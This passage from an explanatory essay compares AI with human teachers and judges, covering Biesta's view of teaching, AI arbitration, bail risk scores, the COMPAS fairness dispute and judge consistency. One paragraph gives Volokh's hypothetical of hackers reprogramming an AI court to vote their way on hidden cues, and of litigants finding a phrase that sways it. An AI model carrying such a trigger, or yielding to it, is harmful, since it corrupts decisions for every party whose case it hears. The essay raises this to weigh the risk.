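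In *Risking Ourselves in Education*, Biesta illustrates subjectification with a story from Homer Lane, who ran a residential school in Dorset from 1913 to 1918, mostly for young people with criminal convictions. Jason, a rough sixteen-year-old, said he would like to smash the school's fussy teacups. Lane handed him a poker and told him to go ahead, which he did. The other boys objected that Lane had dared him to do it, and Jason agreed that he always took a dare because he was no coward. Lane then put his own watch in Jason's hand and dared him to smash that. Jason raised his arm, hesitated, and put the watch down. The next morning he asked for work in the carpentry shop to pay for the dishes.

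Lane let Jason decide how to behave, and the decision was real because Jason could have broken the watch. An AI tutor could describe the same dilemma, but it has no watch of its own to put at risk. Biesta admits that the story is perhaps a little sugar-coated. It is also Lane's own account, and other pupils ran away and got into trouble in the nearby village.

Biesta has a related objection to letting pupils follow their own interests. In Maastricht University's *The world asks something of us*, he says that teaching is "about being given what you were not looking for". An AI tutor that only answers questions can't do this, though a designer could easily make one that brings up unexpected subjects. He adds that AI can generate moral arguments but cannot take responsibility.

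Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning technology who says he has not read Biesta's books, was unimpressed by an interview with him. He replied to the idea that reality offers resistance by saying that software does too, as when the AI model Claude deleted files by mistake. He also found it unclear where Biesta thinks duties come from. *Rethinking Subjectification* (Thompson, 2024) makes a more scholarly criticism, contrasting the purposes Biesta sets for education with the function it has had historically. A teacher with forty pupils and an approaching exam may have little time to attend to pupils' freedom. Biesta describes what a good teacher would attempt, but the case against replacing teachers with AI also needs some evidence that ordinary teachers manage it.

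### Judgement about a particular child

A girl falls asleep in two lessons and hands in nothing for a week. The school's records would justify a detention and a zero. Her teacher knows that her mother has started working nights and that the girl now puts her brothers to bed, so he gives her until Monday to hand in the work and speaks to the school counsellor. He might later notice that she flinches when a particular uncle comes to collect her, which no attendance system would record.

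Records can also show a pattern that no single teacher sees. Six teachers may each dismiss a girl's absence from one lesson, while software flags that she has missed every Thursday since March. Someone still has to ask her why, and she may tell only an adult she trusts, or she may not tell anyone.

A student might tell a chatbot about abuse. *Beyond Classroom Walls* (Mishra, McCaleb and Oster, 2025) reports that students already confide in chatbots and look to them for emotional support. A teacher who hears about abuse usually has a duty to report it, but what a student tells a chatbot may reach no one unless the company has arranged for a person to receive it.

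Education International, the federation of teachers' unions, worries about who answers for mistakes when AI recommends a punishment, a place in special education or a lower stream. It argues that people remain accountable when AI informs a professional's judgement, but that accountability often "evaporates" when AI replaces that judgement. The argument about responsibility in court is similar, but schools often have weaker procedures for recording reasons and hearing appeals. If a teacher makes the decision, the family has someone to complain to, though they may not get a good explanation.

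### Children without a good teacher

Defenders of human teachers tend to compare AI with a good teacher, but many children don't have one. According to *Teachers* (Chaudhary, 2026), UNESCO said in its 2024 global report on teachers that the world would need 44 million more primary and secondary teachers by 2030, over half of them to replace those who leave. An AI tutor doesn't have to match a good teacher to help a child who has no maths teacher. In *Brave New Words*, Khan predicts an affordable tutor for every student, a vision that John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute endorses in Education Next's *AI Tutors*.

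EdTech Hub's *What do AI futures mean for human connection* (2025) warns that human attention could become something only the privileged can buy, while AI tutors provide mass education, especially in poorer countries trying to save money. It compares this with free online university courses, many of which later charged for the more valuable parts. Korchevskyi shares this fear, citing Pew Research Center figures showing that one in five US teenagers from families earning under $30,000 a year does all or nearly all of their homework with chatbots, compared with 7% in families earning $75,000 or more.

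The danger is real, but withholding the AI tutor would not give these children a teacher. The danger is a better argument against governments using cheap tutors as a reason to stop hiring teachers. The defenders' point about motivation also applies, because a child with no adult in the room may be the least likely to keep using the program.

Other children have a teacher who misjudges them. In a separate study of students who had the same teacher for a second year, Hill and Jones found the largest academic gains among students of colour. Most of the teachers were white women, and TIE Online's *The Benefits of Students Staying with the Same Teacher for Two Years* explains that Hill and Jones think the second year reduced the "social distance". If so, these teachers understood some pupils less well than others in the first year, which is all that most pupils get. Jackson's results also mean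 that a teacher well below average at improving behaviour makes pupils less likely to graduate.

A pupil may also prefer a listener who doesn't judge. Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship* argues that AI tools change the human relationship that learning depends on, but accepts that they can help a student who is embarrassed to raise a taboo idea with a judgmental teacher. The same must be true of a fourteen-year-old who still can't subtract and would rather fail than let the class find out. A machine's patience may be hollow in Mishra's sense, but it helps this pupil that nobody is there to think less of him. He could practise subtraction with an AI tutor and still need a teacher to persuade him that he isn't stupid.

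### Teachers and judges compared

A judge's authority comes from her public office, so a convicted defendant has to obey her whether or not he respects her. A teacher has some authority of this kind, but she can't make a child understand something by ordering it. Her claim to the job depends mostly on whether she cares for her pupils and whether they do well. Evidence could therefore settle more of the dispute about teachers than of the one about judges. Proof that an AI judge was accurate would not affect the argument that whoever judges others should be open to judgment too. But if children taught by software learned as much, came to school as often and grew up as independent, little would remain of the case for human teachers except Biesta's view that children should learn from a person.

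Sympathy is also less risky in a classroom than in a courtroom. When a judge gives a tenant another month, the landlord bears the loss, whereas encouraging one pupil takes only some of the teacher's time away from the others. And a school can divide the job, with software setting the fraction exercises while a teacher looks after the children doing them.

Vos would let adults agree to a machine's decision, but a nine-year-old cannot give informed consent to an AI teacher, so her parents and the state would have to choose for her.

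Schools are most like courts when they grade or punish pupils. Favouring one pupil in these decisions is unfair to the rest, and a head teacher who expels a pupil uses public power over someone who has to obey. The pupil's parents can reasonably demand reasons and a chance to appeal, as they could from a court.

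## The case for letting machines decide more

People who want machines to decide more usually start with how badly humans decide. Judges get tired, favour people they like and disagree with one another, and their courts are slow and expensive. Solove and Matsumi, two scholars of technology law, call this the "Awful Human Argument" in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* and reject it. Its supporters only have to show that a machine would do better than the people who now do the job, not that it would be wise or kind.

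### Volokh's blind test

Volokh thinks it shouldn't matter how a judge reaches decisions, as long as the decisions are good. In his test, a program and, say, ten average judges decide the same ten cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing which ones the program wrote. The program passes if it persuades the panel at least as often as the average judge does. Volokh names the test after John Henry, the railroad worker in the folk song who raced a steam drill and won. He compares the machine with the average worker because the railroad couldn't hire a whole team as good as John Henry. The standard is higher for more demanding jobs, so a program for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appellate judges.

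Volokh asks whether an opinion is persuasive rather than correct, because lawyers disagree about what is correct. An evaluator can still say whether an opinion convinced her. To count as convinced, she has to agree with the result, since lawyers often admire the craft of an argument they reject. If a program keeps convincing her that its judgments are right, Volokh sees no sensible way for her to call it a bad judge.

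Such a program could be built on the same idea. In a dispute over a builder's deposit, it would write the best opinion it could for the builder, another for the customer and perhaps a third for splitting the deposit. It would then issue the one it estimated to be most persuasive.

Findings of fact need a different test, because a persuasive account of who drove the car may be false. Volokh would show the program and the judges recorded testimony from cases where the organisers already know the truth, and compare how often each is right.

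To people who want compassion, he similarly answers that the organisers could ask the panel which decisions were the most compassionate. He would introduce AI gradually, starting with court interpreters and moving on to assistants that draft opinions. Once judges almost never had to revise an assistant's drafts, the courts could promote it to judge, much as a law firm promotes an associate to partner. He thinks this would take a constitutional amendment for most federal judgeships in the United States.

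When Volokh proposed this test in 2019, no program could write a good legal brief. Language models now can, and Posner and Saran have since compared one with real judges on the same case. But an opinion can be persuasive because it misstates the record. A retired judge who reads only the opinion won't notice that it relies on a witness who never testified, so the panel would have to read the whole file. Ten cases are also too few to reliably detect rare but ruinous mistakes. A program that makes such a mistake in one case out of fifty would get through ten cases without one about 82% of the time. Volokh would probably reply that nobody tests human judges this way before appointing them, though he suggests that perhaps someone should.

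### Courts as they are

The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao makes a similar comparison for sentencing. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter that responds to him in a book edited by Ryberg and Roberts, reports his view that computers should be compared with the courts as they were before computers, not with an ideal that no court has achieved. This answers some objections well. Someone who rejects a program because it can't fully explain a sentence has to say why it is acceptable for a human judge to explain so little.

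The chapter accepts that a small improvement on the present can be worthwhile, but argues that nobody can recognise an improvement without knowing which ideal the courts are trying to approach. Suppose a program makes burglary sentences much more uniform but six months longer on average. People who care most about equal treatment may call this progress, while people who think the prisons are too full will not. Both groups have compared the program with the present courts, as Chiao asks, and they still disagree. The chapter proposes legitimacy as the measure, which can mean that a court deserves to be obeyed or that people in fact accept its authority.

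Chiao's comparison works best when a program does better on every aim people care about, because then nobody has to rank the aims. For example, fewer defendants might wait in jail without a rise in crime. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for such gains in bail decisions.

Solove and Matsumi doubt that it makes sense to compare human decisions with machine ones. They say it is like comparing apples with oranges, "not rotten apples to fresh ones", because using a machine changes what the decision is about. Easily counted facts get more weight. A file may record that a defendant missed two court dates but not that he was in hospital for one of them. Judges may also focus on how accurately a program predicts reoffending and forget to ask how much a prediction should affect the sentence. The prediction is hard to check, since whether a man reoffends depends partly on the sentence, which can affect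 what he learns in prison and whether anyone employs him afterwards.

These objections are strong against a score with nine factors but weaker against a language model that can read the hospital's letter. Solove and Matsumi also wrote in 2024 that machines could not make the trade-offs in college admissions, where a college wants to be consistent but also to make exceptions for unusual applicants. A current model can easily write an argument for an exception, but the college would still have to decide what its exceptions are for.

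### Like cases, different sentences

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who worked on this problem with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, defines noise as "unwanted variability in judgments". For example, two burglars with the same record who commit the same crime might get sentences of one year and five years because they came before different judges. Noise scatters decisions, unlike bias, which pushes them in one direction. Sunstein argues that algorithms remove noise and can also reduce bias, because they don't rely on mental shortcuts.

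Statisticians often measure error by averaging the squares of the mistakes. This average equals the square of the bias plus the variance, a measure of scatter. Suppose the right sentence for a burglary is three years, and three judges would give one, three and five years. They are right on average, so they have no bias, but their squared errors are 4, 0 and 4, which average about 2.7. A program that always gives three and a half years is biased, yet its squared error is only 0.25. A program that always gives five years is perfectly consistent, but its squared error is 4, which is worse than the judges' average.

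Solove and Matsumi would object to the assumption that three years is right. They think there can be a correct answer about whether someone committed a crime, but not necessarily about how long to imprison him, because the right length depends on what punishment is for. The argument from noise still holds, because researchers can measure how much judges disagree without knowing the right sentence, and the burglar who got five years can complain about the difference whichever theory of punishment is correct.

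Deciding which cases are alike is harder. A nurse who gave her neighbour two tablets and a man who sold two tablets outside a school may have the same offence on their records. If researchers compare sentences using only those records, a judge who treats the two differently will look inconsistent. The best studies avoid this problem by giving several judges the same file.

Sunstein accepts that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if its data come from discriminatory decisions. Volokh replies that bias is easier to find in a program than in a person. Testers can give the program a case, clear it from the program's memory, and repeat it with only the defendant's race changed, whereas a human judge would remember the first version.

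### Cost and delay

A roofer is owed $12,000 by a customer who won't pay. A lawyer would cost nearly as much, and the court can't hear the case for a year, so he settles for $4,000. He has lost two thirds of his money, even though no judge made a mistake. A defendant who is held in jail until trial and then acquitted has lost his freedom for that time, which is worse. Supporters of AI judges count these losses as injustices too, and blame them partly on the shortage of judges.

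Volokh expects cheap and fast AI judging to help poor and middle-class people who can't afford the present system. He thinks this benefit would eventually overcome their unease, and notes that Americans' approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26% in a 1969 poll to 60% in 1978. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, predicts that overburdened courts will find it hard to resist software that can read the papers in a case and draft a ruling.

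Cheaper decisions would help debt collectors as well as people like the roofer. A collector could sue ten thousand people almost as easily as one, and many of them might not know how to answer. Whether access improves depends on who uses the cheaper court and whether the other side can defend itself.

### The AI arbitrator

Volokh suggested trying AI judges first in arbitration, where the parties agree to let a private arbitrator decide their dispute, because he thought many businesses would care more about time and money than about empathy. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit organisation that administers such cases, launched an AI arbitrator. It handles construction disputes between two parties that can be decided on documents alone (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The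 software learned from more than 1,500 past decisions by arbitrators in construction cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025).

Suppose an electrician says a building contractor owes her $60,000 for extra wiring, and the contractor says he never approved the work. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), she pays a $2,500 fee to file the claim, and the contractor has ten business days to agree to the procedure. If he refuses, she gets the fee back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if their contract provides for that. If he agrees, both consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision" that a human arbitrator will review and finalise.

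The electrician then submits her invoices and arguments, the contractor answers, and she can reply. The software summarises their claims, evidence and legal sources, and both sides check the summaries and can point out errors, such as an invoice mistaken for an estimate. The software also selects the human arbitrator from the association's list, though either party can object on grounds such as bias.

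Next, the software prepares an analysis of the main issues, which the arbitrator can comment on, and drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite the draft before signing. According to *AI Arbitrator*, a page on the American Arbitration Association's website, the parties never see the analysis or the draft. The electrician therefore can't tell whether the arbitrator reconsidered the whole case or only fixed the punctuation. Once the award is signed, she can ask the arbitrator to correct an arithmetic error but not to reconsider who should win.

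The American Arbitration Association advertises cost savings of 35–45% from its AI arbitrator, and decisions 20–25% faster than in comparable arbitrations. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave much the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had not produced any awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it.

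The savings in time are modest partly because the parties do most of the slow work, such as looking for invoices, and faster software can't speed that up. On the standard timetable, up to eight weeks can pass between the filing of the claim and the last submission, or ten if there is a counterclaim, and each side can ask for an extra week at every stage of the submissions. The award is due within five business days after the parties have commented on the summaries.

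The need for consent also weakens the argument about access. The contractor keeps the $60,000 while the dispute lasts, so he has little reason to accept a faster procedure once he has fallen out with the electrician. A clause in their original contract would solve this problem, but they may not have thought to include one. The roofer's customer has the same incentive to refuse. The roofer would also face a fee of about a fifth of the claim, although an award can require the customer to pay it.

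The association planned to extend the tool to other industries and larger claims. In April 2026 the law firm Dechert still expected it to cover new types of dispute later that year, but in mid-2026 the association's website offered it only for construction cases. A companion product, the Resolution Simulator, lets one side submit its case and see how an arbitrator might decide it. The result isn't binding, so the other side doesn't have to agree.

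Some supporters see arbitration as preparation for the courts. *The AI Arbitrator*, a May 2026 essay on the American Arbitration Association's website, calls the need for a human judge in every small case "the obvious bottleneck". Its author hopes that good results in arbitration will lead to AI judges for people who choose them. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, led the association when it launched the tool. Clio, an AI company, has since hired her to run its judiciary business, according to Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*.

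### One program in every case

If a quarter of the judges in a city wrongly distrust witnesses with strong accents, three out of four such witnesses will still get a fair hearing. If a single program with the same fault replaces all the judges, none of these witnesses will. Solove and Matsumi make this point about scale, and add that human inconsistency can limit the damage from bias. Consistency, the main attraction of machines in the argument from noise, therefore makes a mistake worse.

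Appeals might not help either. When a human judge misreads a contract, three other judges may well notice. But if a program gets a contract wrong, an appeal court that uses the same program, or one trained on the same material, may repeat the error.

A common error could arise in the AI arbitrator because it learned from past awards. If the arbitrators who wrote them were too ready to believe large contractors, the software could learn the same bias and apply it more consistently than they did.

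The choice of program can affect who wins a case. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which two successive versions of the language model Claude decided the same 99 disputes between consumers and online platforms. They reached the same result in 88. In ten of the other eleven, the newer version ruled for the platform where the older one had ruled for the consumer, which raised the platforms' share of wins from 86% to 95%. The newer version was stricter about requiring consumers to document their claims. This may have been the better reading of the law, and two human arbitrators might have disagreed more often, but their disagreements would probably not have favoured one side so heavily. A platform that writes its own contracts could also choose whichever version suits it.

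Volokh takes the danger of scale seriously. He imagines hackers reprogramming an AI Supreme Court so that it votes their way when certain cues appear in a case. Litigants might also find that a certain phrase in a brief helps them win, and use it in every case until someone noticed. He points out that people bribe and threaten human judges too. Officials could reduce the risk by using several independently built programs, though this would bring back some of the noise.

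### Consent and criminal trials

The electrician and the contractor both chose the AI arbitrator, and their dispute is about money. If they think it makes more mistakes than a person would, they can refuse to use it or allow for the risk in their prices. A defendant doesn't choose to be prosecuted, and compensation can't give him back three years spent in prison. Criminal trials also often depend on whether a witness is lying, a question that a procedure based on documents avoids. Volokh himself expects businesses to accept AI arbitrators long before the public would accept AI judges for criminal defendants.

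A state could ask defendants for their consent, as Vos proposes for litigants in general. But a defendant in jail is less free to refuse. If he can have a machine's verdict tomorrow or a judge's in eight months, he may choose the machine just to get out, even if he is innocent and thinks a judge would be more likely to believe him. The state could make his choice freer by hiring enough judges to try him next week, but then the machine would no longer save him much time.

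## Do risk scores predict better and more fairly than judges?

Bail decisions are good for comparing machines with judges, because much of each decision is a forecast. Researchers have used records from hundreds of thousands of cases to estimate whether a program would have made better choices about whom to release, and whether it would have treated Black and white defendants more fairly.

### How well the scores predict

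The simplest measure of a risk score is the share of its forecasts that come true, but this can mislead. If only 5 in 100 defendants reoffend, a program that predicts that nobody will is right 95% of the time but is no use to a judge. The share of correct forecasts also depends on the threshold for "high risk".

Researchers therefore usually report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of reoffenders a tool flags against the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging moves from the highest score to the lowest. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a tool that ranked every reoffender above every non-reoffender would have an AUC of 1.

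Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Given one person who had the predicted outcome, such as rearrest, and one who did not, a tool with an AUC of 0.7 ranks them wrongly about three times in ten. For nine sentencing tools, studies with more than 500 people found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75. Including smaller studies widens the range to 0.42 to 0.82, where anything below 0.5 is worse than guessing.

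The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people. A tool could rank everyone correctly and still estimate everyone's risk at twice its true level. Researchers can detect this error by checking calibration, for example whether about 10% of the people given a 10% chance of reoffending go on to reoffend. Very few studies report calibration, although a judge needs to know how likely a "high-risk" defendant is to offend as well as where he ranks. Most studies also count only rearrests or new convictions, so they miss crimes that the police never solve. Missed court dates are a more reliable outcome because the court records them itself.

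An AUC of 0.7 is unimpressive, but people may do no better. In one experiment, volunteers with no legal training read short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend. They did about as well as COMPAS, which was right roughly 65% of the time. But the volunteers learned after each guess whether it was correct, which judges don't. In later experiments without this feedback, people did considerably worse. The volunteers also had an easier task than a judge, who has to pick out the useful facts from police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' arguments.

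### What jailed defendants would have done

Comparing a program with real judges is harder, because the data contain outcomes only for the defendants whom the judges released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. Jailed defendants may be riskier than released ones with the same record, because judges can act on information that isn't in the file, such as a man saying in court that he was leaving the state. If many of them are, a program that released them would do worse in practice than in a simulation that assumes they would have behaved like the released defendants.

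In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) partly solved this problem using about 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge had decided on release. They trained a program to predict from the records who would misbehave if released. The program combined many small decision trees, each of which corrected errors left by the ones before. The researchers then used the fact that cases reach New York's judges more or less at random, and that some judges are more lenient than others.

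For example, suppose two judges each get 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. If the strict judge jails everyone the lenient one would, plus ten more, those ten extra jailings prevent three missed court dates. Suppose the program instead picks the ten extra people from the 90 whom the lenient judge released. Because all 90 were released, the researchers know which of them missed court. If six of the program's ten did, jailing those ten would have prevented twice as many missed dates as the strict judge's ten extra jailings, with the same number of people in jail.

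This method doesn't work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the researchers tested different assumptions about how much riskier those defendants were than their recorded data suggested.

In the simulations, the program could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, but violent crime fell too. The program could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

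The judges did worst with the riskiest defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk, not just the riskiest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the judges gave too much weight to the current charge, tending to release high-risk defendants accused of something minor and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous if the charge was serious. A second program, trained only to imitate the judges, also did better than they did. It had learned how they usually decide, presumably without the random variation in their decisions.

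No court was using the program that Kleinberg and colleagues built, and their simulation assumed that judges would always follow it. The tools that courts do use are simpler and may be worse. In a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the PSA's recommendations had a higher false positive rate than the decisions judges made alone. The New York result is therefore good evidence that a well-built program can forecast better than judges, but weak evidence that any particular score does.

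### Which judges make mistakes

Judges may also have aims that aren't built into a program. Suppose a judge knows that young defendants often miss court but releases them anyway, because she thinks jail does them more harm. She would look like a bad forecaster even though her forecasts were accurate. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, points out that Kleinberg and colleagues compared their program with all the judges together. This comparison reveals mistakes only if the judges all have the same aims, apply them equally to every defendant, and have equally good private information.

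Rambachan's own test uses the same New York data but examines each judge separately. It sorts defendants of the same race and age group into ten bands by predicted risk. Suppose 40% of the people a judge releases from the riskiest band miss court. Suppose also that outcomes under more lenient judges suggest at most 25% of the people she jails from the safest band would have missed court if released. She has then treated the safer group as the riskier one. Neither special leniency towards a race or age group nor anything she learned in the courtroom can explain this mistake.

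In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) report results for the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each. Five to eight of them (20% to 32%) failed the test, depending on which defendant traits the researchers assumed could affect the judges' aims. When the researchers counted rearrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64% failed. These are minimum figures, because a judge who passed may still have made mistakes that some unrecorded fact could excuse.

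The worst mistakes were all in the two safest and two riskiest bands, where judges treated people as more alike than they were. No judge failed in the six middle bands. Most of the largest mistakes involved Black defendants.

Rambachan also estimated what would happen if a program took over from the judges who failed. Rambachan scored each outcome by combining the share of released defendants who missed court with the share of all defendants in jail, and compared the worst results consistent with the data. The score never got worse, and improved by up to 20%, when the program decided only the cases at the extremes of risk, where the judges made their mistakes. If the program decided every case, the score could get up to 25% worse, depending on how bad one thinks it is to jail someone who would have returned to court. The data therefore support using a program for plainly safe and plainly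 risky defendants much more strongly than they support replacing the judge.

Even this depends on an assumption about what judges want. A mother looking after a sick child alone, for example, is more likely than most to miss a court date, but a judge may release her because of what jail would do to the child. Her family circumstances aren't in the data, so if such cases are common, the test may count good decisions as mistakes. The cases also predate New York's substantial changes to its bail law in 2019, and Rambachan and Ludwig say researchers still need to find out whether the results hold under the new rules.

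### ProPublica and Northpointe

The best-known dispute about fairness concerns COMPAS, which Wisconsin's Supreme Court, in *State v. Loomis*, allowed judges to consult at sentencing. In 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, compared defendants' COMPAS scores with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been classed as higher risk (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*). Northpointe (now Equivant) replied that its scores meant the same for both races. Black and white defendants rated high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend.

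A later reanalysis found that ProPublica had mistakenly applied a two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, which made reoffending look more common than it was. The error doesn't undermine the finding about wrongly flagged people, because that calculation leaves out everyone who reoffended.

ProPublica and Northpointe had measured different things. ProPublica's measure was the false positive rate, the share of people who would not reoffend whom the tool wrongly flags. Northpointe's was precision, the share of flagged people who do reoffend. Both also depend on the detection rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, then

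false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection rate

In the formula, p times the detection rate is the share of the group who reoffend and are flagged by the tool. Multiplying this by (1 − precision)/precision gives the share who are flagged wrongly, and dividing by 1 − p turns that into a share of those who don't reoffend. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in group A reoffend and 20 of the 100 in group B, and the tool has a detection rate of 80% and a precision of two thirds in both groups.

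| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 | 16 |
| All people flagged | 60 | 24 |
| People wrongly flagged | 20 | 8 |
| People who don't reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

For group A the formula gives 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, and for group B it gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 10%. The tool is equally reliable for both groups in Northpointe's sense, but people who would have stayed out of trouble are four times as likely to be flagged if they are in group A. ProPublica complained about this kind of disparity.

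Officials could cut group A's false positive rate to 10% by flagging only 15 of its members, ten correctly and five wrongly. Precision would still be two thirds, but the tool would miss 40 of the group's 50 reoffenders, compared with four in group B. Officials could instead raise group B's rate to 40% by wrongly flagging 24 more of its members, but this would help nobody in group A. If the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot have the same precision, detection rate and false positive rate in both.

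Which measure matters more depends partly on whether you are the judge or the defendant. A judge who reads a high score wants to know how often people with high scores reoffend, which is precision, while a defendant who would never have reoffended cares about the chance that the tool flags him anyway. Most research has used the judge's measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 11 studies that found pretrial tools generally comparable across racial and ethnic groups, though three studies found them less accurate for defendants of colour. The review relied on measures like Northpointe's, so its findings don't answer ProPublica's complaint.

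The same arithmetic applies to human judges. A judge who jailed people with equal precision and an equal detection rate in both groups would wrongly jail a larger share of group A. Judges also discriminate in ways that the arithmetic doesn't require. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) used the random assignment of New York City judges to allow for differences in average risk between white and Black defendants. It attributed about two thirds of the gap in their release rates to racial discrimination. Some of this was bias, and some came from judging individuals by the average for their race.

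### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Making a program treat groups more equally usually lowers its measured accuracy. Critics say such changes harm the public, because courts will release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think this harm is overstated, because the programs predict arrests rather than crimes. They cite figures showing that Black people account for 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users.

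Suppose 40 of every 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods use illegal drugs, but the police catch 20 of them in one neighbourhood and 10 in the other. A program that learns from arrests will treat the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. By the usual measure this makes it more accurate, even though people in both neighbourhoods use drugs at the same rate. In the example of groups A and B, if policing explained part of the difference between 50 and 20 reoffenders, the real conflict between the two kinds of fairness would be smaller than it looks.

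Using the COMPAS data that ProPublica published, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate that Black defendants had risk scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. They then trained an ordinary statistical model on the data. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to be classed as high-risk in the original data and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. They expect COMPAS itself to widen the gap at least as much.

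They next required a model to class equal shares of each group as high-risk. Its accuracy fell by about 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for everyone else. They consider this loss less serious than it seems, because the model had become worse at predicting a biased outcome. They also argue that a task nearly always has several equally accurate models, and that developers should look for the less discriminatory ones first.

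The second argument is more convincing than the first. Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, in which racial disparities fell along with crime or jailing, suggests that a better program can sometimes be fairer without a trade-off. The results of the equal-shares model are less encouraging, because it seems to have become fairer mainly by flagging very few people as high-risk. The article is inconsistent about which error it calls a false positive. But if its explanation of the results is right, the number of Black defendants wrongly flagged fell from 63 to 2, while the number classed as low-risk who reoffended rose from 107 to 250. Among other defendants, the number classed as low-risk who reoffended rose from 124 to 171.

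Cofone and Khern-am-nuai could reply that many of those 250 people came to notice only because the police watched them more closely. They admit that no reliable data exist on who actually commits crimes, so nobody can check how many, and they can't show that their fairer model predicts real crime better. Their objection is weaker in bail cases where the question is whether someone will come to court, though biased arrests can still raise a defendant's score through his criminal record.

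### How consistent judges are

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) examine whether judges already follow something like a formula. They studied 22,361 bail cases that 21 magistrates decided between 2020 and 2025 in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In each case, a magistrate either granted a personal bond, which lets a defendant go home without paying anything upfront, or set cash bail. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases.

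For each magistrate, the researchers looked for short decision trees that reproduced the decisions. A tree might split cases first by whether the defendant is under 25, then by whether he has missed court before. Often several trees worked about equally well, so the researchers kept all the good ones. The share of cases that none of a magistrate's trees could predict ranged from 2% to 33% across magistrates, and was about 18% overall.

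The researchers read the files for 100 of these cases and found an explanation every time. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with the boxes for both kinds of bond ticked. In others the magistrate knew something that the county's data left out. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. Two other defendants faced the same charge of assaulting a family member, and their records looked alike. The one who got a personal bond had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle. The magistrate refused a personal bond to the other, who had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child.

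After the researchers set aside the unexplained cases, a decision tree with at most five levels of questions matched at least 85% of the decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. This fits an older British experiment, in which a rule with only two factors best described how most magistrates decided on bail. In Harris County, though, the rules differed between magistrates. Age mattered for all 21, and being African American was among the 15 most important factors for 12 of them. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the rules that best described two of the magistrates gave opposite answers 94% of the time.

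The researchers also matched cases with similar records. A single magistrate reached the same outcome in similar cases 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Manchanda and colleagues call the second figure close to random guessing, but a coin toss may not be the right comparison. Two magistrates who each refused 82.5% of personal bonds at random would agree about 71% of the time. The 55% figure may therefore reflect how the researchers chose the cases, or large differences in how often each magistrate refused bonds.

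Some of this disagreement may also be justified, as it was for the two assaults. But missing facts should lower a magistrate's agreement with himself about as much as his agreement with a colleague, so the gap between 76% and 55% is better evidence of inconsistency than either figure alone. The gap suggests that a defendant's chance of going home without paying depends considerably on which magistrate is on duty.

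People who want machines to make more of the decisions can argue that if most magistrates already follow a simple formula, the county might as well choose one, publish it and apply it to everybody. Defenders of human judges can point to the man who missed a court date because he was in custody elsewhere. A formula would have counted that against him. Manchanda and colleagues oppose replacing judges, partly because the records contain so many errors.

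The 100 files are weaker evidence for human judgement than they appear. The researchers relied largely on the magistrates' own written reasons, and a magistrate can nearly always find a reason for an exception. The files don't show whether the same magistrate would have made that exception for the next defendant. A language model could also have read in the paperwork how severe the two assaults were. The study didn't follow the defendants to see who came back to court, so a magistrate whose decisions fitted a formula well may have been consistently wrong.

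## Do language models apply the law better than judges?

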